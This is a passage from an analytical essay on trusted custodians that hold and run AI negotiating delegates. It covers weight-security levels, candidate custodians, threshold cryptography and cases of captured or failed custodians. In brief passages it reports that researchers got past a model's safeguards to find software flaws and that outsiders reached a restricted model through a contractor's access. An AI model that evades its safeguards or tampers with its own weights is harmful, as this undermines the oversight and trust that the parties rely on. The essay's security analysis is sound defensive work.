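| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; eight independent layers of security |

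The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep out anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes to turn level 5 into a standard that companies can adopt.

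In 2026 the leading AI companies are at about level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story of 4 December in which two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from earlier in the year, also estimates level 3 and credits Anthropic with a few level 4 measures. It adds that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. No major cloud provider appears to have published a rating on this scale.

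A custodian may find it easier than a lab to reach a high security level because its job is simpler. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. That would disrupt a lab full of researchers, but a custodian with one frozen delegate might need to give only five people access. Experts also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data would cripple legitimate use. A delegate that answers 100 messages a day sends well under a megabyte of text, so a hardware limit of one megabyte a day wouldn't interfere with it. Under that limit, a thief would need about 1,100 years to copy 400 gigabytes of weights over the network.

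RAND's levels concern theft, however. Its report leaves unauthorised changes out of scope, although some of its measures help with both. A counterpart cares more about such changes than about theft. If the delegate uses a model that anyone can download, a thief gains nothing by stealing the weights, but an intruder could still edit the custodian's copy.

A limit on outgoing data does not protect a secret as short as a minimum price. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas research know-how can leak in a conversation. A minimum price can leak the same way, so very few people at the custodian should be able to read it.

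The contract will have to set the security standard, because the law mostly doesn't. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law that will require large AI developers to protect weights against theft and tampering from 1 January 2027. A custodian that develops no models would probably fall outside it. The standard should also cover the custodian's cryptography. Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) reports that the two companies have brought forward to 2027 a security upgrade they had planned for several years later. A custodian with long-lived keys has the same reason to upgrade early.

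### Comparing the candidates

The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical organisation of each kind.

| Candidate | Independence | Security | Computing | Testing | Solvency | Legal standing | Who might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow firm | Good | Fair | Weak | Weak | Fair | Good | Firms |
| Cloud provider | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Firms |
| AI evaluator | Fair | Weak | Weak | Good | Weak | Fair | Firms |
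| Bank or clearing house | Fair | Good | Fair | Weak | Good | Good | Firms |
| Arbitral institution | Good | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair | Good | Firms and some states |
| Government AI institute | Weak | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Domestic firms and allies |
| Neutral state | Good | Fair | Fair | Weak | Good | Fair | States |
| International body | Good | Fair | Weak | Weak | Fair | Fair | States |

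An escrow firm already holds property for people who distrust each other, and it could adapt its existing contracts. But it has few GPUs and few staff who can test a language model. It could rent GPUs and hire testers, but the counterpart would then have to trust the GPU provider and the testers too.

A cloud provider has the machines and the security staff, and it could afford to pay for a serious mistake. Amazon's Bedrock service shows that a cloud provider can run a model while keeping the model's developer out. Its weakness as a neutral party is that it does business with almost everyone. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. Such ties hardly matter to a valve supplier and its buyer, unless one of them is a much bigger cloud customer than the other. AWS would be a poor choice for a negotiation between Anthropic and a rival lab.

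Independent evaluators know the most about testing models, and in late 2026 they gained unusually close access to the labs. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic compared the six to examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

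These terms suit an examiner better than a custodian. They let evaluators study a lab's models, but they don't put the evaluators in control of the machines or stop the lab from changing a model. The publication terms would also need to change. Suppose an evaluator discovers, a week before the buyer starts to build its factory, that the supplier has altered its delegate. If the supplier obtains a two-week delay in publication, the buyer will learn of the change a week too late. A custody contract should let the evaluator tell both sides immediately whether the delegate matches the manifest, since that answer contains nothing confidential. Most evaluators are also too small to compensate a buyer for a useless factory, and they need the labs' goodwill to study the newest models.

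A bank or clearing house is better equipped to handle money. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial trade and completes the trade if one of them defaults, using deposits collected from its members. It could hold a delegate's forfeits in the same way. Its rulebook also binds all its members, so they wouldn't have to negotiate a new custody contract for each deal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such an arrangement "federated governance": several organisations run AI agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole. Some clearing houses belong to their largest members, though, which is a problem if one of those members is the principal.

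An arbitral institution, such as the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration court, could appoint the examiner and administer disputes. It has no suitable machines, so another organisation would run the delegate. Its decisions are easy to enforce abroad because more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards.

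### When the parties are states

In a dispute between two firms, a court can make up for some of a custodian's weaknesses by freezing the principal's assets, awarding damages and ordering the custodian to preserve the deposit. A commercial custodian can therefore do much of its job by detecting cheating and keeping good evidence. Level 3 security is probably enough for most such contracts, unless a government takes an interest in the outcome.

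States usually have no such court. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved consent, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. The custodian therefore has to prevent a change physically, or give the other state enough warning to protect itself. Both states' intelligence services may also target the custodian, which calls for level 4 or 5. If two of the richest AI companies are at about level 3, we can't safely assume that any candidate in the table reaches level 4 today.

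Government AI institutes have the relevant skills. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the UK AI Security Institute as confirming the rapid advance in hacking ability shown by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But an institute answers to its own government, so a rival state is unlikely to accept it as custodian. It would be a more plausible choice for two domestic firms or for close allies.

A neutral state has done something similar with money. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, held in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank paid out the money as agreed. Neither the United States nor Iran had to trust the other to act first. To release the money, Algeria only had to confirm a single visible event, while a state that hosts a delegate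 may have to resist pressure from both sides for years. The host's own spies could also be a threat. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

An international body can keep a deposit in a country that doesn't own it. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The agency's board approved the reserve in 2010, but the first uranium didn't arrive until 2019. An AI custodian that took nine years to open would miss several generations of models. International organisations also generally have immunity from national courts, so a party harmed by the custodian's mistake might be unable to sue.

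### Joint custody

No candidate rates well on every point, so the parties may do better with several. An escrow firm could hold the keys, a cloud provider could run the machines, and an evaluator could test the updates. Each task then goes to someone competent, but any of them can still fail or cheat. To guard against this, the parties can give several custodians the same task and require some of them to agree.

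Several custodians can share control of a decryption key through a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three custodians one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, so any two custodians can work out the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic that makes this strictly true. Replacing the line with a curve that takes three points to determine would require all three custodians.

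The custodians still have to combine their shares on some machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy the key. Threshold signatures avoid this problem for the delegate's signing key. Each custodian uses its share to compute part of the signature, and nobody ever assembles the whole key.

Suppose that each custodian is corruptible with probability 0.4 and unavailable with probability 0.05, all independently. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an improper release needs at least two corrupt custodians:

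3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

Under a 3-of-3 rule, an improper update passes only if all three custodians approve it, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064. A proper update fails under a 2-of-3 rule if at least two custodians are unavailable, and under a 3-of-3 rule if any one is unavailable, which has probability 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

| Rule | Improper release | Proper update blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian alone | 0.4 | 0.05 |
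| 2 of 3 | 0.352 | 0.007 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.064 | 0.143 |

With custodians this corruptible, the 2-of-3 rule is hardly safer than a single custodian. In the entry game, the incumbent still has a 35.2 per cent chance of being able to soften its delegate, which is above one third, so the entrant should enter. If each custodian has only a 10 per cent chance of being corruptible, the chance of improper release under 2-of-3 falls to 2.8 per cent.

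Under the 3-of-3 rule, a single corrupt custodian can block a decision by refusing to cooperate, a drawback the table leaves out. The chance that at least one of the three is corruptible is 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784. A refusal does little harm when the custodians are voting on a change to a frozen delegate, because the delegate stays as it was. But if all three have to sign the delegate's answers, a supplier that regrets its promise needs to bribe only one of them to block an acceptance. The parties could therefore require all three custodians to approve a change to the delegate, but only two to sign its answers.

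These figures are too optimistic if the custodians tend to fail together. They may rent from the same cloud provider, run the same faulty software or answer to the same government. If their failures are perfectly correlated, three custodians are no better than one, and the chances go back to 0.4 and 0.05 under either rule. If a common cause affects all three alike half the time, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance of improper release under 3-of-3 rises from 0.064 to 0.232. Adding a fourth custodian with the same ties, and requiring all four to agree, would reduce this only to 0.213. The parties would gain more by choosing custodians with different owners, software and home countries.

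Correlation has the opposite effect on availability under 3-of-3. It lowers the chance of a blocked update from 0.143 to 0.096, because breakdowns that happen together affect fewer days in total.

### Splitting the model itself

Custodians can also share the model instead of its key. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Miljan Martic and colleagues at DeepMind proposed giving each holder part of the neural network, so that the holders have to cooperate to run it. Someone with one part could retrain the rest, so they measured how much training that would take. Replacing the missing part was harder for agents trained by trial and error in games than for image classifiers. The difficulty depended more on which part was missing than on how many weights it contained. They concluded that splitting might be feasible where training is very expensive.

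Running a model in pieces has since become routine. In 2022 the Petals project let volunteers host different layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and run it together over the internet at about one token a second. Other researchers have used secure multiparty computation, in which several computers run a model jointly without any of them seeing its weights. This is much more secret but was extremely slow at first. In 2023 a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of 7 billion weights, so a 200-token reply would have taken almost 17 hours. Confidential computing is now a more practical way to hide weights from a host, although RAND considered it unready for production in mid-2024.

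Splitting a model's layers among several custodians protects it from theft but can make secret retuning easier, because each custodian can alter the layers it holds. For a delegate, it is better to have three custodians each run a complete copy on identical machines, with software that always gives the same answer to the same input. The counterpart accepts an answer only if at least two custodians sign it, so one dishonest custodian can't change the result. This costs about three times as much to run and gives thieves three places to steal the weights from.

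### Doing without a custodian

Some researchers would rather not rely on a trusted third party at all. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) consider AI agents that need to know each other's parameters but don't want to reveal their own. If a mediator vouches for the parameters instead, an agent can bribe it to lie. This carries little risk for the mediator, because no single agent can prove that the mediator cheated. Sun and colleagues therefore favour decentralised devices such as smart contracts.

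In the entry game, a smart contract could hold the incumbent's deposit and send it to a charity if the incumbent fails to fight. The entrant couldn't bribe a custodian to return the money. But a program on a blockchain can't detect a price war, so the firms would have to trust someone to report it. They would also have to trust the code, anyone who can upgrade it, and the operators who decide the order of transactions. Sun and colleagues describe how such operators can profit by looking at other people's pending transactions and inserting their own first. This kind of smart contract covers only payments, not the delegate's other behavior.

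A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them, could cover more of the delegate's behaviour. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such methods could handle models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, which is fast enough for a slow negotiation. The counterpart would still have to trust the cryptography and whoever certified the original deposit. The proof also doesn't show that the principal gave the delegate honest information, or that it sent every answer the delegate produced.

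Attar and colleagues, at the Toulouse School of Economics and elsewhere, solved a narrower problem without a third party. Their scheme uses a secret coin toss to protect a worker's pay contract from renegotiation. A blockchain can't toss a coin in private, so their working version tosses it in public, and the worker secretly chooses which side will favour her. She first records a hash of her choice and reveals it only if the original contract takes effect.

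This scheme still relies on a trustworthy source of randomness and on courts. Someone has to tell the program how the work turned out, and only the threat of legal punishment deters them from lying. The scheme also requires that neither side can change the contract alone. A principal with access to its delegate's weights can retune the delegate without making anyone an offer, so the scheme can protect a pay contract but not a delegate's general behaviour.

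*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to replacing a custodian. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents covered by the contract and controls the agent's only route to the outside world. Before each tool use, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action follows the contract's rules. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

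In the main example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family. It may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The hotel then receives a 5, so the agent books another hotel rated 8. The rules hold whatever the agent is trying to do, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the agent's bias.

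Like ordinary code outside the model, the Airlock could enforce the valve supplier's promise by blocking any rejection of an offer of at least 1.2 times cost. The delegate might still stall, since checking its actions doesn't make it act, so the contract could treat silence at the deadline as acceptance.

The parties would still need to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone can host an Airlock, because both sides can use attestation to check which software is running, but a host could still unplug the machine or attack its chips. Some rules need a judgement, such as how good a hotel is. For these, the parties can appoint an "expert" whose verdict counts as true. If the expert is an AI model with a fixed prompt, somebody has to make sure that the model doesn't change, which is the original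 custody problem on a smaller scale.

The method doesn't verify the delegate's model. It covers only rules that the parties can state precisely, which is enough for a minimum price or a spending limit. A merger negotiator would still need a custodian if its counterpart relies on its judgement about dozens of issues that nobody listed in advance.

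## How custodians fail or are captured

A custodian that can run, sign for or change a delegate is an obvious target for anyone who wants the delegate to behave differently. Pressure can come from the principal, the counterpart, the model's developer or the government of the country where the servers are. A custodian can also fail without pressure, for example by going bankrupt. Custodians of AI delegates are too new to have a record of failures, so the evidence comes from similar businesses, the closest of which is cloud hosting.

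### A depositor changes the terms

Amazon Bedrock customers had relied on AWS to keep their prompts and the models' answers from the models' developers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Bedrock passed many customers' legal and procurement reviews because of this guarantee.

The guarantee stopped covering the newest models on 9 June 2026, when AWS announced that customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic before they could use its Claude Fable 5 model on Bedrock. Anthropic, which deposits its weights with AWS, required human review and 30 days' storage of all prompts and answers. AWS said the data would leave its security boundary.

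Anthropic's reason was safety. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Thieves using a customer's stolen login are also hard to spot without a record of past traffic. Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without their explicit permission.

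Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis replied that Bedrock's selling point had been neutrality. He accepted that the safety reason might be sound, but objected to the legal exposure, since Anthropic would now have access to confidential material, and to the lack of warning. Anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for a company's whole account, and AWS published instructions for blocking this only after the launch.

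Later events suggest that Anthropic could have had its monitoring done without receiving the data. By about the start of September, when Fable 5.1 came out, AWS was doing the human review itself. AWS's *Data retention* now states that Bedrock shares no content with model developers, although AWS keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may read them. Anthropic has designed a system in which customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, automated checks look for misuse, and the customer's staff review anything suspicious. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no storage. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says this option lasts through 31 December 2026.

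This was a mild case because AWS announced the change, applied it only to new models, and let customers stay with older ones. But it shows that a host that needs a developer's next model is likely to accept the developer's conditions. A delegate's custodian could face the same demand, and its logs contain both sides' secrets. The custody contract should specify, for the whole term, who may read the logs. If the developer insists on monitoring, the custodian can run the developer's automated checks itself without handing over the logs.

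### Orders from the host state

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, gave no details of the security concern, and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

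The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that access to Fable 5 had returned worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws.

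If the valve supplier's delegate had run on Fable 5 that month, a ten-day negotiation could have begun and ended while the delegate was unavailable. The model's return would have caused a second problem by retuning any delegate whose manifest lists its model and filters. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers whatever it blocks.

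A custodian can't promise to disobey such an order. The default terms for an emergency halt can apply in the meantime, and the counterpart should be free to withdraw if the delegate can't return unchanged. A second copy in another country helps against a local order or a power cut, but may not help against export controls, which can forbid sending the weights abroad or letting foreigners use them. A model that anyone can already download is probably safer for cross-border negotiations.

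The Russian assets at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for financial institutions, have been stuck for much longer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU sanctions immobilised the Russian central bank's assets there, so Russia still owns them but can't use them. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion, out of a balance sheet of €241 billion. The figure was €204 billion at the end of September, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). The EU also takes a large part of the profit Euroclear earns on these assets, about €6.6 billion by mid-July.

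The EU changed the rules for freezing the Russian Central Bank's assets while they were in custody. The freeze used to lapse unless EU governments unanimously renewed it every six months. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) removed that requirement in December 2025. The freeze can now continue for as long as the economic risks do, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

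EU leaders also debated using the assets to help Ukraine. They chose a joint loan of €90 billion instead, according to Belga News Agency's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*. The debate returned in September 2026, when Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026) discussed whether an EU custodian might win over Belgium, which had opposed using the money. Shandra (2026), in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, reported in November that the EU would keep the assets, which remain frozen, out of the talks on its next long-term budget.

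Euroclear now faces conflicting demands from the Russian and EU legal systems. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled against it in the Russian central bank's claim over the frozen assets, and in July it lost its appeal. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) puts the damages at more than $250 billion, while Euroclear has about €9.2 billion of core capital. The rating agency Fitch still considers the risk to the company remote over the next year or so, because EU law doesn't recognise the Russian ruling.

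The EU was responding to an invasion, and few disputes between states will provoke so severe a response. But Euroclear's neutrality made no difference, because it has to obey the law where it operates. International law strongly protects central bank reserves from seizure by foreign courts, but that hasn't restored Russia's access either. Two states that deposit a delegate abroad should choose a host with little interest in their dispute and sign a treaty with it to protect the deposit. They should also spread control over several countries, so that one government's order isn't enough to change the delegate.

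### An owner nobody knew about

A neutral company can be captured without its customers knowing. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and Switzerland's neutrality was part of the appeal. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had many of its machines built with hidden weaknesses, which let them read messages that the buyers believed were secret. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020, drawing partly on a secret CIA history.

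There had been warnings about Crypto AG. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the owners. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that American intelligence had rigged the company's machines. Crypto AG denied such claims and kept many of its customers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993.

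A custody contract can require the custodian to name the people who ultimately own and control it, but an intelligence service would give false names. Safeguards that don't depend on knowing the owner are more useful. Attestation is one, if each side's experts have read the software it identifies. Two rival states can also each name a custodian and require both to approve any change. A secret American owner of one custodian would then gain little unless it had also corrupted the custodian that the rival state chose.

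### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how far an inspector may go to keep a paying customer. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested new auditing rules for two years on 233 plants, chosen at random from 473. The other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

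Auditors under the old rules reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

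Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the false reports came from the incentives and not simply from incompetence. The trial can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

The reform fits a delegate's examiner better than its host. Moving a running delegate between randomly chosen hosts would be risky, but the parties can agree on a list of, say, five examiners and draw one at random for each inspection. They can pay the fees into a fund at the start, so no examiner depends on the principal for its next job. Another examiner should repeat some of the tests.

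### A dishonest inspector

Sometimes an otherwise sound organisation has a corrupt employee. In the early 1990s Ron Harris checked the software in gambling machines for the Nevada Gaming Control Board. He used his position to rig some slot machines, tampering with the board's own testing equipment so that routine inspections helped him do it. He later used his inside knowledge to predict the results of keno, a lottery-like game. In 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City, which made the casino suspicious. The investigation led to Harris, who went to prison.

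The board's inspections could not expose Harris because he helped carry them out. A delegate's custodian could have the same weakness, since the employee who recomputes the hashes could use a program that always reports a match. The custodian should therefore require two people from different teams to load a delegate, each using checking software from a different source. Visiting examiners should bring their own tools.

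### How large a bribe a custodian can resist

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, is the classic analysis of this kind of collusion. In Tirole's model, an owner employs a supervisor to report on a worker. If the supervisor finds evidence that the worker would like to hide, the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. One remedy is for the owner to pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the evidence as the worker could offer for hiding it.

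A simpler condition uses a penalty in place of the reward. Let *p* be the chance that somebody detects a betrayal, *L* the custodian's loss if that happens, and *B* the bribe. A custodian that cares only about money stays honest if

*pL* > *B*

In the entry game, a secret switch after entry is worth 2 units to the incumbent and 3 to the entrant, so together they could offer a bribe of up to 5. If there is a 50% chance of detection, *L* must exceed 10 units, or two and a half times what the incumbent earns from an uncontested market, to make any such bribe unprofitable.

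A slightly lower minimum bribe is enough to deter an entrant that plans ahead. If the custodian won't accept less than 4.5 units and the incumbent would pay at most 2, the entrant would have to add 2.5 to obtain an outcome worth 2 to it, so it does better by staying out. Entry is profitable only if the bribe is below 4 units. But an entrant that has already come in by mistake would still contribute up to 3, so a minimum of 5 is still safer.

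The chance of detection depends on who is harmed. If the custodian helps a supplier break a promise, the buyer loses money and has a reason to investigate. In the entry game, both firms are pleased with the switch, so neither will complain. Outsiders can see there was no price war, but the custodian can blame a malfunction. The contract should therefore require an independent examination whenever a delegate visibly fails to do what it declared it would do, even if neither side asks for one.

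The condition shows why a small custodian may be unfit to guard a large stake. Suppose one unit is $1 million and the custodian's whole business is worth $3 million. Even if the contract sets a $20 million penalty, the custodian can't lose more money than its business is worth, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. If detection were certain, *pL* would still be only 3, and the firms could offer 5. The managers' fear of prison adds to the loss, but the parties can't easily tell by how much.

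Large custodians can also protect too much relative to their own worth. Suppose a custodian worth $30 million holds 15 delegates, and each delegate's principal would pay $2 million for a secret change. With an even chance of detection, betraying one counterpart would cost the custodian $15 million on average, so it would refuse. But betraying all 15 at once would bring in $30 million, and it can't lose more than $30 million however many of them find out. A custodian should disclose the total value of the commitments it protects and stop taking new ones well before the potential gain from betraying them all reaches its own worth.

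The condition also has to hold for every employee who could make the change alone. An engineer earning $150,000 a year may accept a far smaller bribe than the company would. If a change needs two people, the briber has to pay both and risks approaching someone who reports the offer.

### When a custodian is sold, robbed or bankrupt

A principal that can't bribe a small custodian may be able to buy the company instead. Buying it can even be cheaper than bribing it, because the principal gets a working business for its money. The contract should forbid the custodian from selling itself to either side or its affiliates.

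Custodians also change hands for ordinary reasons. Espach, in *Iron Mountain's software escrow*, traces the sales of one of the best-known escrow businesses. In May 2021 Iron Mountain agreed to sell it to the British company NCC Group for $220 million, and the sale closed the next month. NCC later ran the business as Escode, then sold it in May 2026 to investment funds managed by TDR Capital, in a deal that valued it at £275 million. A customer who signed with Iron Mountain before the first sale is therefore dealing with the business's third owner in five years. Espach works for a rival escrow firm, Codekeeper, and has an interest in making this sound alarming, but he accepts that the sales don't reflect badly on the service.

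A delegate's counterpart has reason to care who owns the custodian, because it agreed to trust a particular organisation. A software customer may care less, as long as it can get the code when it needs to. An investment fund that buys the custodian may also own one of the principal's suppliers or competitors. The contract should require notice before any sale and let either side move the deposit to a successor that both accepted at the start. The deposit should go straight from the old custodian to the new one, so that the principal can't use a sale to get its delegate back.

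An intruder can ruin a custodian in weeks. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and kept quiet. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran noticed a browser warning and asked about it on a public forum. Investigators later found signs that someone had used the false Google certificate to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

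DigiNotar's silence suggests that heavy penalties can discourage disclosure, since a custodian that expects to lose everything if people learn of an accident has a strong reason to hide it. The contract should therefore penalize a failure much less if the custodian reports it within a day than if somebody else discovers it.

If an intruder only copies the weights, the delegate still behaves as declared, so the counterpart keeps its protection. The principal is in danger, because the thief can rehearse against the copy. If the intruder can also use the signing key, as the DigiNotar intruder could in effect, the counterpart can no longer rely on any signed message. The custodian has to tell both sides immediately, and they should treat any message signed since the break-in as unconfirmed until an examiner has replayed the log.

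If a custodian goes bankrupt, its creditors may claim the servers, so the contract should state that the deposit and any money held for the parties don't belong to the custodian, and the custodian should keep both separate from its own property. A principal that has paid for the full term in advance could lose the unused fees, which is a reason to hold them in a separate account that pays the custodian monthly. The signing key is hard to replace because it never leaves the failed custodian's hardware. The supply contract can list the successor's public key from the start, on the condition that the key has no force until both sides have received formal notice of the failure.

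### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it is good against | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a common fund | A principal that rewards leniency with fees | Bribes, or hopes of other business from the principal |
| Random assignment of examiners | Cosy relationships and bribes arranged in advance | A corrupt host, or a list on which every name is weak |
| Bonds | Bribes, if somebody is likely to detect the betrayal | Orders from a state |
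| Public logs | Quiet changes, and different stories told to different people | False entries |
| Rights of inspection | Tampered tools and poor security | Weaknesses too well hidden for the inspectors to recognise |
| Immunities | Court orders and seizures in the host state | A host state that breaks its word |
| A successor named in advance | Bankruptcy, sale and resignation | Capture that nobody has noticed |

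Several of these remedies change one part of the bribery condition. Random assignment makes a bribe harder to arrange, because the briber doesn't know whom to pay until shortly before the inspection. Logs and inspections raise *p*, and bonds raise *L*. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the custodian worth $3 million would need a bond of more than $7 million to resist an offer of $5 million. If better inspections raised the chance of detection to 90 per cent, a bond of about $2.6 million would be enough, so it is often cheaper to start with inspection.

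The bond has to be the custodian's own money or money it must repay. Ordinary insurance compensates the buyer but can leave the custodian no worse off, unless the insurer can make the custodian repay losses it caused deliberately. The forfeited bond shouldn't go to anyone who could share it with the custodian.

Public logs became a standard remedy on the web after the DigiNotar affair. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs that anyone can read and nobody can edit undetected. Website owners can check these logs for certificates they never requested. A delegate's custodian could similarly publish the hash of every manifest it runs and every change it approves, without revealing their contents. The log would contain only what the custodian enters, so the parties also need attestation, despite the risk of physical attacks on the chips.

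Immunity can also block a cheated buyer's claim, so the parties should limit it to seizures and orders that affect the deposit. They should also require the custodian to accept arbitration of claims by either side.

When the parties are two firms, the best value probably comes from a randomly chosen examiner, fees paid in advance into a common fund, and a bond proportionate to what is at stake. Bonds matter less between states, because a government can offer a custodian more than almost any bond is worth and can also threaten people. States should put more effort into inspection and into dividing control among custodians in different countries.

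### What the counterpart would notice

The cases differ greatly in how long it took outsiders to find out.

| Failure | How outsiders learned of it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| New data terms on Bedrock | AWS announced them | None |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | The model stopped working | Hours at most |
| Intrusion at DigiNotar | A user saw a browser warning | About two months |
| Rigging by Ron Harris | An accomplice won a suspicious jackpot | About two years |
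| False pollution audits in Gujarat | Researchers repeated the measurements | Probably years |
| Secret ownership of Crypto AG | Journalists obtained secret histories | 50 years for the full story |

A counterpart will normally notice a shutdown, a bankruptcy or a public order from a state. These events can be costly, especially for a buyer that has already built its factory, but the buyer knows about them and can invoke its default terms or look for another supplier. A sale of the custodian is easy to miss unless the contract requires notice.

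When a custodian is compromised by bribery, secret ownership, tampered checking tools or lenient examiners, the buyer still receives valid signatures and clean reports. It may then build a factory that it would never have risked without a custodian, and end up worse off than if it had trusted nobody. In the entry game, a custodian might secretly agree before entry to soften the delegate if the entrant arrives. An entrant that still believes in the delegate's commitment stays out and gets nothing, although it could have entered and earned 2 units. The incumbent collects its full 4 units even though the commitment no longer exists.

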